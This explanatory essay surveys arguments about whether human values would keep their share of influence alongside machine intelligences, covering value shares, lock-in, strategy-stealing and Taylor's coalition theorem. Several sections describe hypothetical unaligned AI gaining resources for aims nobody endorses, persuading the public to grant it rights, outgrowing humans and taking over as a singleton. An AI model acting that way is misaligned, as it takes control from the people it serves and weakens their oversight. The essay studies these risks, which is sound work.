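# Would human values keep their share of influence in a future with many machine intelligences?

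## What would it mean for human values to keep their share of the future?

People who write about the long-run effects of artificial intelligence often sort the possible outcomes by how many parties end up in charge. In a *multipolar future*, many separate agents (people, companies, governments or machines) hold power, and none can dictate to the rest. The alternative is a *singleton*, a single decision-maker of any kind that can settle the world's most important questions. The best-known danger from AI is that a machine takes over and becomes a singleton. Another worry is that even if nobody takes over, machines would do most of the work and manage much of the property, and the things humans care about might count for less and less over decades or centuries, even though humans would still be around. Some writers argue instead that whoever holds influence when such machines arrive will keep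 roughly the same share for a very long time.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as an agency that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a powerful enough machine, or even a moral code that everybody follows because its followers favour one another. A singleton can also contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, so a world with many agents is multipolar only if no singleton governs them. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. If so, a multipolar future may be only temporary, though the division of influence during that period could still decide whose values the singleton serves.

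With a singleton, the fate of human values depends mostly on what one decision-maker wants. A multipolar future is harder to think about. *Superintelligence 17*, an instalment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that we also need to know how the agents will interact.

### Why machines raise the question

Paul Christiano (2014), in *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, expects three things of machines that can do whatever humans can do. Economic growth will speed up at least tenfold, human wages will probably fall very far, and human values will stop being the only thing that shapes the future. He calls the third effect more speculative than the other two and also more important in the long run. (Christiano's post dates from August 2014. A reprint gives 2013, which cannot be right, since the post mentions the video *Humans Need Not Apply*, and that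 came out on 13 August 2014.)

Christiano starts by contrasting processes that aim at something with processes that don't. Asteroid impacts, shifting tectonic plates and bottles piling up in landfills can all affect what the world will look like in fifty years, but they don't push it in a consistent direction. Humans do, because they want particular outcomes and act to get them. As their abilities have grown, their deliberate actions have come to matter more relative to everything else. Christiano finds this reassuring, because if people are almost the only goal-directed force, a future in which they survive should look more or less how they want.

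Organisations are already a partial exception, and Christiano uses PepsiCo as an example. It would be surprising today to find PepsiCo controlling 30% of the world's resources in pursuit of a corporate mission that no human finds interesting, because the company consists of humans who are legally bound to act in the interest of other humans. If machines ran such a company, it could keep making things that people buy while pursuing something people don't value for its own sake, such as the company's profit. Society might require the company to seek profit only where that benefits humans, but Christiano thinks this sounds complicated and declines to predict whether it would happen.

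He also doesn't expect human managers to keep up. He imagines some part of a population of 7 billion trying to direct the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, at least a thousand for every living person, and then 70 trillion. In his scenario, the machines working without close human management come to outnumber and outperform the ones under it. But an owner does not need to supervise every worker if the managers share the owner's aims. An *aligned AI*, meaning one that acts for its owner or user as that person would want, could manage the other workers. The number of machine workers is therefore a reason to expect the end of human management, but whether it also ends human influence depends on the managers' aims.

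Christiano expects people to put up little resistance to machines with alien aims accumulating resources. He thinks most people do not much care whether those who hold resources share their long-term values, but he offers no survey or historical case to support this, so it is an informed guess. He also thinks machines could make a plausible and persuasive case that they deserve equal moral standing, and that an increasingly cosmopolitan public would hesitate to take their property or deny them rights. He concedes that, of his three effects, this is the one coordination is most likely to prevent, since regulation here would burden people much less than trying to stop growth or preserve human jobs.

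### Shares of what?

The "share" that human values might keep is a share of *influence*, which means control over resources or decisions that shape the future. A *value share* is the fraction of all influence that serves a given set of values. The idea comes from an earlier post, *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, where Christiano (2014) proposes asking which values a resource serves instead of who controls it. He describes people and organisations as "soups of potentially conflicting values", so one person's holdings may serve several values at once. Values in this sense include both a utilitarian's concern for everyone's welfare and a single politician's self-interest.

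The *human share* is the combined value share of everything that any human wants. It can differ a lot from the share that humans legally own. If human shareholders hold all the stock of the autonomous firm, but its managers forever reinvest all its earnings in a mission of their own, the firm's resources add nothing to the human share. A factory that no person has entered for a century counts in full if its machines run it as its owners would wish.

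Suppose 99% of a world's resources serve human values and 1% serve the values of unaligned machines. Will those shares stay the same? People tend to mix up four different questions when they ask this.

One question is whether humans as a whole keep their 99% share against the machines. Most of the dispute is about this, and the human share measures it directly.

The 99% is itself divided among different human values. If 70 points of it first go to people's comfort and that of their families, 20 to the aims of nations and religions, and 9 to the welfare of strangers and distant generations, and in some later century the figures are 5, 15 and 79, the human share has not changed, but most of what people wanted at the start has nearly vanished. Christiano predicted something close to this in an earlier essay, *Why might the future be good?*. He expected those who care most about the far future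 to save more and plan further ahead, so that their values would gain on those of people who mainly want a good life now. He thought that preferences about one's own fate would eventually die out. So a writer who expects humans to keep their share of influence may also expect a vast redistribution among human values. A stable human share therefore gives a family little assurance that its own way of life will last.

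It also matters whether anyone is getting poorer. Suppose an economy starts at 100 units, with 99 serving humans and 1 serving machines, then grows a thousandfold while the human share falls from 99% to 1%. Humans end up with 1,000 units, about ten times what they had, and the machines with 99,000. Humans gain in absolute terms whenever the economy's growth multiple exceeds their old share divided by their new one, which here is 99. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. Christiano puts the doubling time of the world economy in the twentieth century at around 15 years, so growth on this scale would take about 150 years at that pace, and about 15 years at ten times that pace.

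Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of loss in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In *relative disempowerment*, humans keep a lot of wealth and purchasing power, but their share of economic influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Kulveit and colleagues regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct economic resources towards the ends it chooses.

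The milder case can also turn into the harsher one, because not everything grows. Kulveit and colleagues note that machines might outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials, and push up the price of necessities. If the supply of farmland stays fixed while everything else multiplies, a fall in humans' share from 99% to 1% leaves them with about a hundredth of the farmland they had. A tenfold gain in total wealth is worth less if most of it has to be spent on food. Humanity's total resources could also grow tenfold while most people get nothing. In the scenario that *Superintelligence 17* summarises, capital earns all the income, so humans who own capital become very wealthy, while those who own none depend on charity or redistribution.

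Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models how human welfare can differ from the human share of resources. Humans hold a share *x* of all resources, and AI can raise the productivity *s* of whatever they hold. For calculations, the human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), which rises steeply and then flattens. Before AI, humans have everything (*x* = 1) and *s* is 1, so their payoff is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. To stay as well off as before, they need a share of 1/*s*, which is 0.1% if AI makes resources a thousand times as productive. At that productivity, a 1% share gives a payoff above 0.9999, and a 99% share gives hardly any more.

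The last result comes from the shape of the curve, which suits things people can have enough of, such as food, medicine and comfort. It doesn't fit the goals of someone who wants as many happy lives as possible across the galaxy, or who wants humanity to decide what becomes of the galaxy. For that person, a 1% share is close to a total loss, however rich it makes everyone. Growth by itself doesn't guarantee even the 0.1% share. Mohseni points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the bargaining failed. For humans facing far more capable machines, that could be less than they had before AI.

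### From resources to outcomes

Even if humans always held 99% of resources, that might not mean that 99% of what finally happens is what they want. It would if each party spent its resources only on its own territory and left the others alone. In politics, though, a majority with 99% of the votes can leave the other 1% with no say.

Threats work in the opposite direction. Machines with 1 unit might be able to destroy 30 of the humans' 99 units, at the cost of their own. If the threat is credible and humans can't stop it, humans are better off with any settlement that leaves them more than 69. The machines could then get as much as 31% of the total with 1% of the resources. In Mohseni's model too, a party can get better terms if it is able to damage the other. How large this effect is in practice depends on defence, retaliation and law, but the example shows that a party's share of outcomes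 can differ from its share of resources.

Competition can also leave everyone worse off. Bostrom lists arms races, which are expensive even when no war follows, and a race to colonise space that uses up the resources the racers are after. Such a contest might leave humans with their 99% share of a very small total.

### Three predictions

People who have thought about the 99-to-1 world disagree about how the shares of influence would change over time. The first prediction is that they would stay the same. Christiano reaches this conclusion from a simple model of saving and reinvestment, and he calls a lasting concentration of influence plausible "though very far from certain". A related argument is that humans with 99% of the influence could copy whatever strategy works for the machines with 1%.

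On a second view, influence drifts from humans to machines, perhaps until their shares are reversed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people largely because they needed human labour and thought. Once machines supply both, the pressure to serve people weakens, and a loss of influence in one of these systems speeds up the loss in the others. At least at first, this is partly compatible with the prediction of stable shares. Christiano himself warns that the transition may shift a great deal of influence to machines with alien values, and that the result may then become fixed. Someone could therefore expect drift during the transition and stability from then on.

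The third prediction is that *selection* might wear away both the 99% and the 1% in the example, in favour of whatever values spread best. Selection is the process by which agents with some traits gain influence and others lose it. Two recent models support part of this prediction. In Mohseni's model, AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, and alignment lasts only while something reliably penalises them. In the artificial economy of *Interactive Alignment* (2026), simple altruism towards humans soon gives way to selfish mutants that allocate humans less, but a population can hold out if its members enforce the norm on one another and also punish those who fail to enforce it. Both models are mathematical, and they assume that machines differ in how much they keep and that their successors inherit these differences.

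In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano argues that selfishness would not win by default, because any agent that cares about the distant future has the same reason to survive and gather resources, whether it wants to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of itself. He thinks selection favours patience, the willingness to give up consumption now for influence later, which is compatible with almost any goal.

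## Why might machine intelligence make an early distribution of influence last?

The argument for stable shares starts from a model in Christiano's *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*. In this model, most of the world's resources in one period come from its resources in the period before, and whoever controls the old resources normally controls the new ones too. If everybody reinvests everything, the total grows but nobody's share changes. Christiano calls the model naive and admits that it doesn't fit the evidence, but he thinks machine intelligence could make it roughly true.

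In symbols, let s_i(t) be the fraction of all resources that serves value i at time t. Let g_i be the factor by which those resources grow in one period, so that 5% growth means g_i = 1.05. Then:

s_i(t+1) = s_i(t)g_i / Σ s_j(t)g_j

The numerator is what value i has after one period of growth, and the denominator is the total for all values. If every value has the same growth factor, the factor cancels, however large it is, and the shares don't change. For example, if 99 units serve humans and 1 serves machines, doubling both gives 198 and 2, so the machines still have 1%. If growth factors differ, the ratio of value i's share to value k's is multiplied by g_i/g_k every period.

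Shares of influence in Christiano's model stabilize only once the most patient values hold nearly everything, because those values invest the most. After that, a group that acquired 1% of the world's resources could expect to keep 1% for a very long time.

Christiano also considers whether accidental losses would change this result. If accidents destroy 1% of everything each year in a world that would otherwise grow by 2%, the world grows by about 1% and shares don't change. If other people pick up what an owner loses, being well placed to pick things up is a kind of capital, and an owner with 1% of the world's resources can buy 1% of it.

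This reply assumes that every owner can own a share of every asset. An owner who can't may keep their share of the world only on average. Suppose a 1% share either doubles or vanishes each decade, with equal chances. The expected share stays at 1%, but after six decades the owner has a 1 in 64 chance of holding 64% of the world and a 63 in 64 chance of holding nothing. Christiano's claim is about expected shares, so it is true of this gamble as well as of a steady 1%. A group that wants its values to survive therefore has to diversify its holdings as well as invest them.

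### Why history has not worked this way

Christiano thinks the division of wealth a thousand years ago had little effect on today's world, or at least no effect that anyone could have predicted. People with long-term aims also don't dominate the economy by saving almost all they earn. He thinks this is mostly because people are the world's most important resource, and nobody can control the people of the future, however much wealth they have now.

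Values don't pass reliably from parents to children. If 1% of today's adults share some outlook, how many of the next generation share it will depend on human nature and the accidents of individual lives. Adults also change their minds. Christiano thinks society drifts towards an equilibrium that hardly depends on what any single generation decided.

Wages also reduce the share of influence that owners of capital keep. In Christiano's example, someone who owns 1% of the world's capital receives only 0.3% of world output, because most output goes to workers. Even an owner who received a full 1% would probably lose much of it to taxes or confiscation. When owners die, they have to leave their resources to managers who want slightly different things, so the values those resources serve shift a little with each handover.

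### What machines would change

Christiano imagines a world in which cheap machine labour has pushed human wages below subsistence. He thinks this is inevitable, and even desirable if people manage it well. Humans' only economic role in this world would be to decide how to use what they own. He argues that each of the four obstacles would then weaken or disappear.

Owners could probably, eventually, choose the values of their machine workers, and machines could do the same for the machines they build. If 1% of all machines share a set of values and own 1% of all resources, they can ensure that 1% of new machines share those values. Owners could solve the manager problem in a similar way, by designing a machine that wants exactly what its owner wants. Once technology has stopped changing much, that machine or its copies could stay in the job indefinitely.

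If machines did all the work, wages would no longer reduce the share of income that goes to owners, because an owner of 1% of the world's resources would own about 1% of the machine workers and collect 1% of what they earn. This would also shift some income from human values to machine values. Suppose that 5% of capital serves the values of unaligned machines, that all workers are human, and that wages make up 70% of income. Then 5% of the other 30%, or 1.5% of all income, serves the machines' values. When machines take over the work and wages disappear, that figure rises to 5%, so the human share of income falls from 98.5% to 95% without anyone buying or seizing anything. The change among humans is much bigger, since people who lived on wages and own nothing now depend on what others give them.

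Christiano's answer on taxes and confiscation is less convincing. He expects machines to be persuasive enough to win political representation. If 1% of machines share someone's values, he sees no particular reason for politics to reduce the influence of those values. This argument holds only if votes are distributed in roughly the same way as wealth. If a group with 1% of the wealth could make enough copies of itself to cast 40% of the votes, it would have a strong incentive to vote itself a larger share.

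### How small losses add up

Christiano's other replies depend on machines passing on values much more accurately than parents do. An example with invented numbers gives a rough sense of the accuracy needed. Suppose half the population holds some value, and society tends to pull that share back to a long-run average of 10%, so the initial gap is 40 percentage points. If each generation keeps half the gap, 20 points remain after one generation and 10 after two. After 40 generations, or about a thousand years, less than a trillionth of the gap remains (0.5^40). If each generation instead keeps 99.9% of the gap, about 96% of it remains after 40 generations, and about 48% of the population still holds the value.

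Human generations last about 25 years, but owners might replace their machines every year. A thousand years would then contain a thousand generations, and if each kept 99.9% of the distance, only about 37% would remain at the end. With monthly replacement, almost none would remain. To keep 96% for a million years with yearly replacement, each new generation could lose only about one part in 25 million.

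Losses build up when each generation copies its values from the one before. People have no alternative, because they can't ask their ancestors what they meant. Machines could keep the original values and compare every new generation with them, so a mistake in one century need not carry over to the next. Much of the technical case for lasting values relies on this difference.

### Storing values and applying them

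*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, would make *lock-in* technically possible. Lock-in is a state in which some feature of civilisation, such as its dominant values, persists for an extremely long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a society with AGI could store detailed values without loss and build institutions that pursue them faithfully. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers backed such an institution, it could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They say much less about whether anyone would want to lock in values this way.

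Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its writers would have thought of new situations. *AGI and Lock-In* proposes instead preserving whole minds that people could consult about new questions. These could be emulations of human brains or specially designed machines. The method would work for almost any goal, such as keeping decisions democratic, enforcing a ban on certain weapons, or making sure that people revere a particular religion.

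Finnveden estimated how much redundancy a computer would need to preserve a petabyte of data, about 8 quadrillion bits, for a billion years. At the error rate of ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 errors per 100 billion bits per day, a single bit has a 0.4% chance of surviving that long unchanged. If the computer keeps three copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day, an error lasts only if at least two copies flip on the same day. The petabyte would still accumulate about a million errors. With five copies of each bit, the whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of surviving intact.

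To guard against earthquakes and careless deletions, Finnveden's scheme also keeps the data at five sites. Even if each site had a one in a thousand chance of failing on any given day, at least one would almost certainly be working at all times, provided that someone replaced each loss within a day. The full scheme takes 25 times the original storage. But the estimate assumes that the sites fail independently and that a working civilisation is always there to repair them. A war could make both assumptions false at once, so for a society capable of running such a scheme, politics is probably a bigger danger to its records than faulty memory.

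Trammell also worried about the cost. A civilisation that spends 24/25 of its storage on backups might lose out to a less careful rival. Finnveden agreed that this would be a serious handicap if it applied to all data, but backing up a few crucial files, such as the minds of some decision-makers, would be cheap. He added that random errors might not turn a society's values into different, equally effective ones. They might split it into squabbling factions that a united enemy could easily conquer, in which case even a society that didn't care about value drift would want to prevent them. (*Value drift* is change over time in what influential agents want that earlier agents neither chose nor would endorse.)

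A perfect record of a set of values doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. To be useful, a machine has to learn about the world, and what it learns may change its goals. If those goals sit in a separate file, protecting the file might be enough. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and *AGI and Lock-In* allows that machines' values might be too. The paper suggests that before a major decision, an institution could start up a fresh copy of the original stored mind, which has had no chance to drift, and tell it only what it needs to know. The institution could also give several copies the information in different ways and have them debate the decision. For routine work, it could reset its machines often or have others watch over them.

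These checks work much better against random mistakes than against mistakes that all the copies share. If five copies each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a question, the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If the 10% comes from a flaw in their common design, they will all be wrong on the same questions, so voting doesn't help.

Wei Dai raised this problem in reply to the paper, using an imaginary civilisation committed to hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. One of its machines finds an argument that a new way of arranging matter would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the machines accept it because they share a weakness in their reasoning. The civilisation then spends its resources on something its founders never wanted, even though its stored values are intact. Dai doubted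 that anyone could build a filter to catch such arguments reliably, since whoever designs the filter might have the same weakness.

Finnveden broadly agreed. A civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many conditions and have many different people and machines review it, and he guessed that a competent civilisation that wanted the right answer would probably find it. Alternatively, it could forbid its machines to do anything resembling ethics or philosophy, though he called this a bad idea. Dai pointed out that new technology often raises philosophical questions, such as how to use it safely, so a ban on philosophy might hold back technology too. He also thought the amount a civilisation would lose through lock-in mattered more than whether lock-in was possible. A method that preserved its values but made it give up 99% of what it could have achieved would not be worth using.

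Some changes in values would not count as drift. *AGI and Lock-In* allows that institutions which think hard about ethics might end up agreeing, wherever they started. If so, parties willing to reconsider what they want could see their shares of influence change completely without losing anything they would still care about. At least for them, the early distribution of influence would matter much less than Christiano's model suggests.

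In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson (2022) makes a broader objection. The philosopher William MacAskill had argued in *What We Owe the Future* that immortal machines could keep the same values forever. Hanson replies that immortality is far from enough. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can in principle live forever, yet their values often change greatly. Software need not age either, but people keep changing it, and it stops working properly as the things around it change.

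Software is a better comparison than firms, because firms consist of people, and Christiano expects machines to make it possible to replace those people. An old program stored on a disk stays the same, but there may be no computer left that can run it. Someone has to update it, and each update could change what it does. Stored values would have the same problem for as long as technology keeps changing, so the case for lasting values is strongest after technology has stopped changing and weakest during the upheaval that would produce these machines.

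### Enforcement, treaties and territory

To keep their influence, the holders of a set of values must also keep their resources. *AGI and Lock-In* considers an institution that already dominates the world economically and militarily. Such an institution could build loyal machines that far outnumber everybody else's, and use them to stop people from making weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or leaving to settle unclaimed parts of space. The paper concludes that the institution could probably stay in control until it met aliens or ran out of usable resources.

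*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill's essay for the research group Forethought, describes how a dominant power might make a constitution permanent. The power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and want it enforced. Police and military machines would obey the constitution and refer disputes to this AGI. Storing copies of the AGI in several places would protect it from destruction, and the original version could be restored to check whether its successors had strayed. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton about the US Constitution instead of leaving its interpretation to the Supreme Court.

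Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way. This matters more for a multipolar future, because a treaty could fix each side's share directly, even if one side would otherwise have grown faster. Each country would need to verify that all the police and military machines on both sides were loyal to the treaty. MacAskill thinks this would be possible in principle once people can look inside an AGI and understand what it is trying to do.

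He also expects the old causes of change to weaken. Rulers might stop dying. If Stalin could have copied his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People could design their successors to agree with them, or alter their own minds so they could never abandon their religion or party. If moral progress depends on new generations thinking differently from their parents, even a society without a dictator might lock in its current moral views this way.

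Territory could have a similar effect if it becomes much easier to defend than to attack, which MacAskill thinks might be true of star systems. The first owners could then keep them indefinitely, and any later trades would start from that first division. If settlers could claim whatever star systems they reached, the most powerful groups at the time would get most of them, while an auction would favour the richest. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output could send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies beyond it.

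MacAskill acknowledges that every past period in which defence was easier than attack ended, including the ages of castles and trench warfare. But he argues that new inventions could no longer shift the balance once everything had been invented, so if defence still had the advantage then, it would keep it. Nobody knows which side the final technology would favour, so this is a reason to take permanent borders seriously, but not to expect them.

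A group could also gain permanent control in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can make themselves secure for ten years, use those years to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure forty more. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risks shrink. If, for illustration, the leaders have a 90% chance of surviving each stage, they have only a 35% chance of getting through ten stages, which would last about 10,000 years. With enough stages, failure becomes practically certain. But if the risk starts at 10% and halves at every stage, they have about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

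MacAskill isn't certain about any of this. He expects events this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the long-run future will be, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

However, a world government that lasted forever would preserve its own values, not the earlier distribution of influence. If three groups start with 60%, 30% and 10% of the influence and the largest takes over, its values may last for a billion years, while the other two groups keep only what it allows them. MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all the others after AGI. Hanson doubts that any power will take over and impose unchanging values, and expects competition to keep changing them. Christiano's stable shares require a world where nobody takes over and competition doesn't gradually change what the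 participants want.

Finnveden conceded that having many competing powers could prevent lock-in, but he described two ways such a world might still become stable. The powers could agree on a lasting compromise institution, or each could make its own values stable while its dealings with the others became very predictable, perhaps because defence was much easier than attack. He thought both had a non-trivial probability, partly because they sounded plausible and he hadn't heard strong arguments for any particular alternative.

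*AGI and Lock-In* also describes how values might stabilize without any special effort, which would require four conditions to hold together. Technology would have to stop changing, people would have to stop dying, and anyone would have to be able to give machines any goal cheaply and reliably. Machines would also have to be equally good at gathering resources whatever their final goals, or some values would gradually crowd out others. Such a world is close to the one Christiano's model requires.

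### Which distribution would last

Until those conditions hold, shares could change a lot. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, notes that countries keep their relative sizes if they all grow at the same exponential rate. After AGI, growth may keep speeding up for a time, and a country that is ahead could then pull further ahead. Davidson concludes that the leading country in AI could eventually produce over 99% of world output, though only if it tried hard to.

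Suppose two countries start with economies of 60 and 40 units, and each one's growth rate is proportional to its own size. The larger begins by growing at 6% a year and the smaller at 4%, and both speed up as they expand. After 15 years they have 600 and 100 units, so the leader's share has risen from 60% to 86%. Eighteen months later it is 98%. This happens even if both countries save the same fraction of their income. Real growth couldn't follow this formula for long, because it soon gives an infinite economy, and technology that spread to the smaller country would narrow the gap.

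Britain's rise during the industrial revolution is a precedent for a large shift. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, and he estimates that a similar rise would bring the United States to about 70%. The United States would reach roughly that share if it started with a little under a quarter of world output and the ratio of its output to everyone else's rose eightfold.

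Resources in space could widen such a lead or just preserve it. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest of the solar system would dominate the economy. Davidson argues that a race for these resources would create a dominant country only if the winner took much more than its existing share, for instance if a country with 60% of world output could seize over 90% of the solar system. If everyone got resources in proportion to their existing shares, the race would only make those shares permanent.

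Davidson discusses a contest between countries, but much the same reasoning applies to humans and unaligned machines. If machines with alien values pulled ahead before the shares of influence became fixed, humanity might lose most of what its future could have been, even without a disaster. Christiano, borrowing Bostrom's terms, describes this as the world ending with a "whimper" rather than a "bang".

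Machines that can hold on to their values would help humans keep their share of influence only if people first learn to choose those values. Otherwise, the machines' reliability would help to preserve any mistake in that choice. In 2022, *AGI and Lock-In* described people as still worse at predicting and controlling advanced AI than at predicting and controlling one another. The paper said people could probably solve this problem with enough time and effort, but took no view on whether they would do so in time. It warned that humans could permanently lose control if people kept building more capable machines without solving it.

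Christiano also cautions against taking comfort in tolerance. Any feeling that machines deserve freedom and a fair part of the future is itself a human preference, and he sees no more reason to expect machines to share it automatically than to expect bacteria or corporations to.

A shift in influence from humans to machines might not cause much alarm while it was happening. Suppose machines start with 1 unit of resources, which doubles every year for ten years, and humans start with 99 units, which double every two years. The humans end up with 3,168 units, 32 times what they started with, and the machines have 1,024. The machines' share has risen from 1% to 24%. If everyone's resources grow at the same rate from then on, that share will stay at 24%.

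## Can humans copy whatever strategy the machines use?

If humans and machines grow at the same rate, their shares stay the same. Machines that plan better than people might find ways to grow faster, but one reply is that humans could then do the same thing. If some investment earns a high return for a machine with 1% of the world's resources, a group of humans with another 1% could make the same kind of investment, and humans with 99% between them could form 99 such groups. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) bases this reply on a theorem by Jessica Taylor about a simple kind of game.

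### Taylor's theorem

In Taylor's game, n players divide a fixed total. Each player chooses an action from the same list. Their shares depend on these actions and on a fact x about the world, which the players may not know. The game is *unit-sum*, meaning that no share is negative and the shares add up to 1. It is *symmetric* if players' identities don't affect the shares, so two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. Players can form a *coalition*, which chooses all its members' actions together. A coalition's *policy* is the probability with which it picks each combination of actions.

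Taylor proved that a large enough coalition can secure a share roughly in line with its size. Let k be a whole number greater than 1. If a coalition contains at least (k−1)/k of the players and knows everyone else's policy, it has a policy that gives it an expected share of at least (k−1)/k, whatever the value of x.

In the proof, m is the number of players outside the coalition. They are at most 1/k of all n players, so the coalition has at least (k−1)m members and can form k−1 teams of m players each, perhaps with a few players left over. Each team picks its actions at random with the same odds as the outsiders, independently of everyone else. There are now k groups of m players that behave in the same way, and because the game is symmetric, each group has the same expected share. No share is negative and the total is 1, so the k equal shares add up to at most 1, which means the outsiders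 can expect at most 1/k and the coalition gets the rest.

With 99 humans and one AI, k is 100 and each team is a single person. If the AI mines asteroids with 70% probability and builds factories with 30% probability, every human rolls dice with the same odds. Each of the 100 players has an expected share of 1%, so the humans together expect 99%. They don't need to know whether mining or building works better, because copying the AI's odds makes their strategy as good as the AI's. As with Christiano's model of saving, though, the guarantee covers only the expected share, so the humans could still end up with nothing in a game where one player takes everything.

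A majority can sometimes get much more than its proportional share. In another of Taylor's games, everyone names a number from 1 to 1,000, and the players who named the most popular number split the total. The 99 humans can secretly agree on a number chosen at random. The AI has one chance in a thousand of naming the same number, and even then it gets only a hundredth of the total, so its expected share is one in 100,000. But a group of 51 could do the same to a group of 49, whether the larger group is human or machine, so even a large minority can't count on a fair share in every symmetric game.

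### Where the guarantee runs out

The theorem assumes that the game is symmetric and that the coalition knows its rivals' policy, not just their past actions. A machine that owns a harbour might get rich by expanding it, but that doesn't help a person who owns a farm. The farmer has to copy how the machine turns a situation into a plan, which may be hard to infer from its behaviour.

Even when both conditions hold, a majority may get less than its size would suggest. Suppose five players each pick red or blue. Each player in the larger group pays one coin to each player in the smaller group, and if all five pick the same colour, nobody pays. Two of the players agree to act as partners, one picking red and the other blue. If the other three all pick blue, the partner on red collects four coins and the partner on blue pays one, so the partners gain three. If two of the three pick blue and one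 picks red, the partner on red collects three coins and the partner on blue pays two, so the partners gain one. The same holds with the colours reversed. The other three lose coins as a group every time, even if they see what the partners have picked before they choose.

This becomes a unit-sum game if every player starts with two coins, the most anyone can lose, and payoffs are measured as shares of the ten coins. The three players start with 60% and finish with at most 50%, which is exactly the share that Taylor's theorem guarantees them with k = 2. Two of them can copy the partners by picking different colours, but the third has nobody to pair with and loses two coins, one to each pair.

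The share a majority can secure by copying therefore depends on how many full teams it can form, each as large as the rival group. Out of 100 players, 66 humans facing 34 machines can form only one team of 34, which guarantees them half. With 67 humans and 33 machines, they can form two teams, and the guarantee jumps to two thirds. With 99 humans and one machine, no humans are left over. The theorem is thus most useful to humans while machines are a small minority.

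### From the game to the world

Christiano needs something like symmetry to hold outside the game. His *strategy-stealing assumption* is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of *flexible influence*, which they can decide later how to use. Flexibility matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas a machine whose only goal is paperclips can start gathering materials for them immediately.

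The term "strategy-stealing" comes from the theory of board games. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, since an extra mark on the board never hurts. This shows that the first player can do at least as well as the second, but not how. According to *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021), a post written under the guidance of the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, this argument almost never applies directly to AI.

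Christiano expects an aligned AI to find its strategy using whatever procedure the unaligned AI used to find its own. Humans would not have to watch a hostile machine and repeat its moves, or know its policy, but they would need machines that work for them and plan as well as the hostile one does.

He gives some reasons to believe the assumption but admits there is no clean argument for it. He thinks people's decisions mostly affect the far future by changing how much weight different preferences have, or by causing extinction. The range of possible achievements depends mainly on distant stars that nobody can influence yet. Settling space sooner would give access to more resources, but decisions made now would change the date by only decades, while astronomical events take many millions of years.

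Preferences now get much of their influence from the resources controlled by the people who hold them. Strategies for gaining resources look easy to copy, because an aligned AI can do what an unaligned AI would do and put the money into a different bank account. Some strategies depend on how many others share your values, such as doing business mainly with those who do. Christiano points out that a majority can copy these from a minority, but not the other way round. Other strategies depend on the details of an institution, such as an obscure parliamentary rule that happens to favour one side. Humans may have no equivalent move in that parliament, though as a group they might be able to replace the parliament itself.

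He concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true, but is close enough that people can act as if it were and then study the ways it might fail. He lists eleven of these, including that people may save less than machines and that each generation may want different things from the last. The rest of this section covers advantages that humans might be unable to copy even if they saved as much as machines.

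### If humans can't direct their machines

Christiano considers AI misalignment the most important way the assumption could fail. If every sufficiently clever AI ended up wanting to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be a useful strategy only for people who wanted the same thing. He replies that people have to solve this problem. To satisfy the assumption, they need an AI that gains flexible influence for its users as well as an unaligned AI gains it for itself, which is a lower standard than understanding everything humans value.

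A small shortfall in returns would add up. If machines that humans can trust earn 9% a year and unaligned ones earn 10%, the unaligned machines' share grows from 1% to half of the total in about 500 years.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for a newsletter, agreed that humans who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and weren't fighting one another would probably keep at least 99%. He was less sure how they would get into that position. If people failed to solve alignment and deployed the machines anyway, he expected unaligned machines to end up with most of the resources. He thought the 99-to-1 world was more likely to arise if people mostly solved the problem but a few unaligned machines were built by accident or out of malice. Christiano added in the comments that people who could have had an aligned AI may also hand their resources to some other kind because it seems like a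 good idea at the time.

An AI can also be obedient and still favour some of its owner's values over others. Hubinger tried to make this precise in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*. He measures how good a system is at pursuing a goal by how lucky someone choosing actions at random would have to be to do equally well. A system that does as well as a random pick from the best 1/1,024 of the available actions has 10 bits of *optimisation power* for that goal, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. In general, a system that matches a random pick from the best fraction q has −log₂ q bits. The number of bits depends on how the random picks are made, and Hubinger suggests giving simple courses of action more weight than complicated ones.

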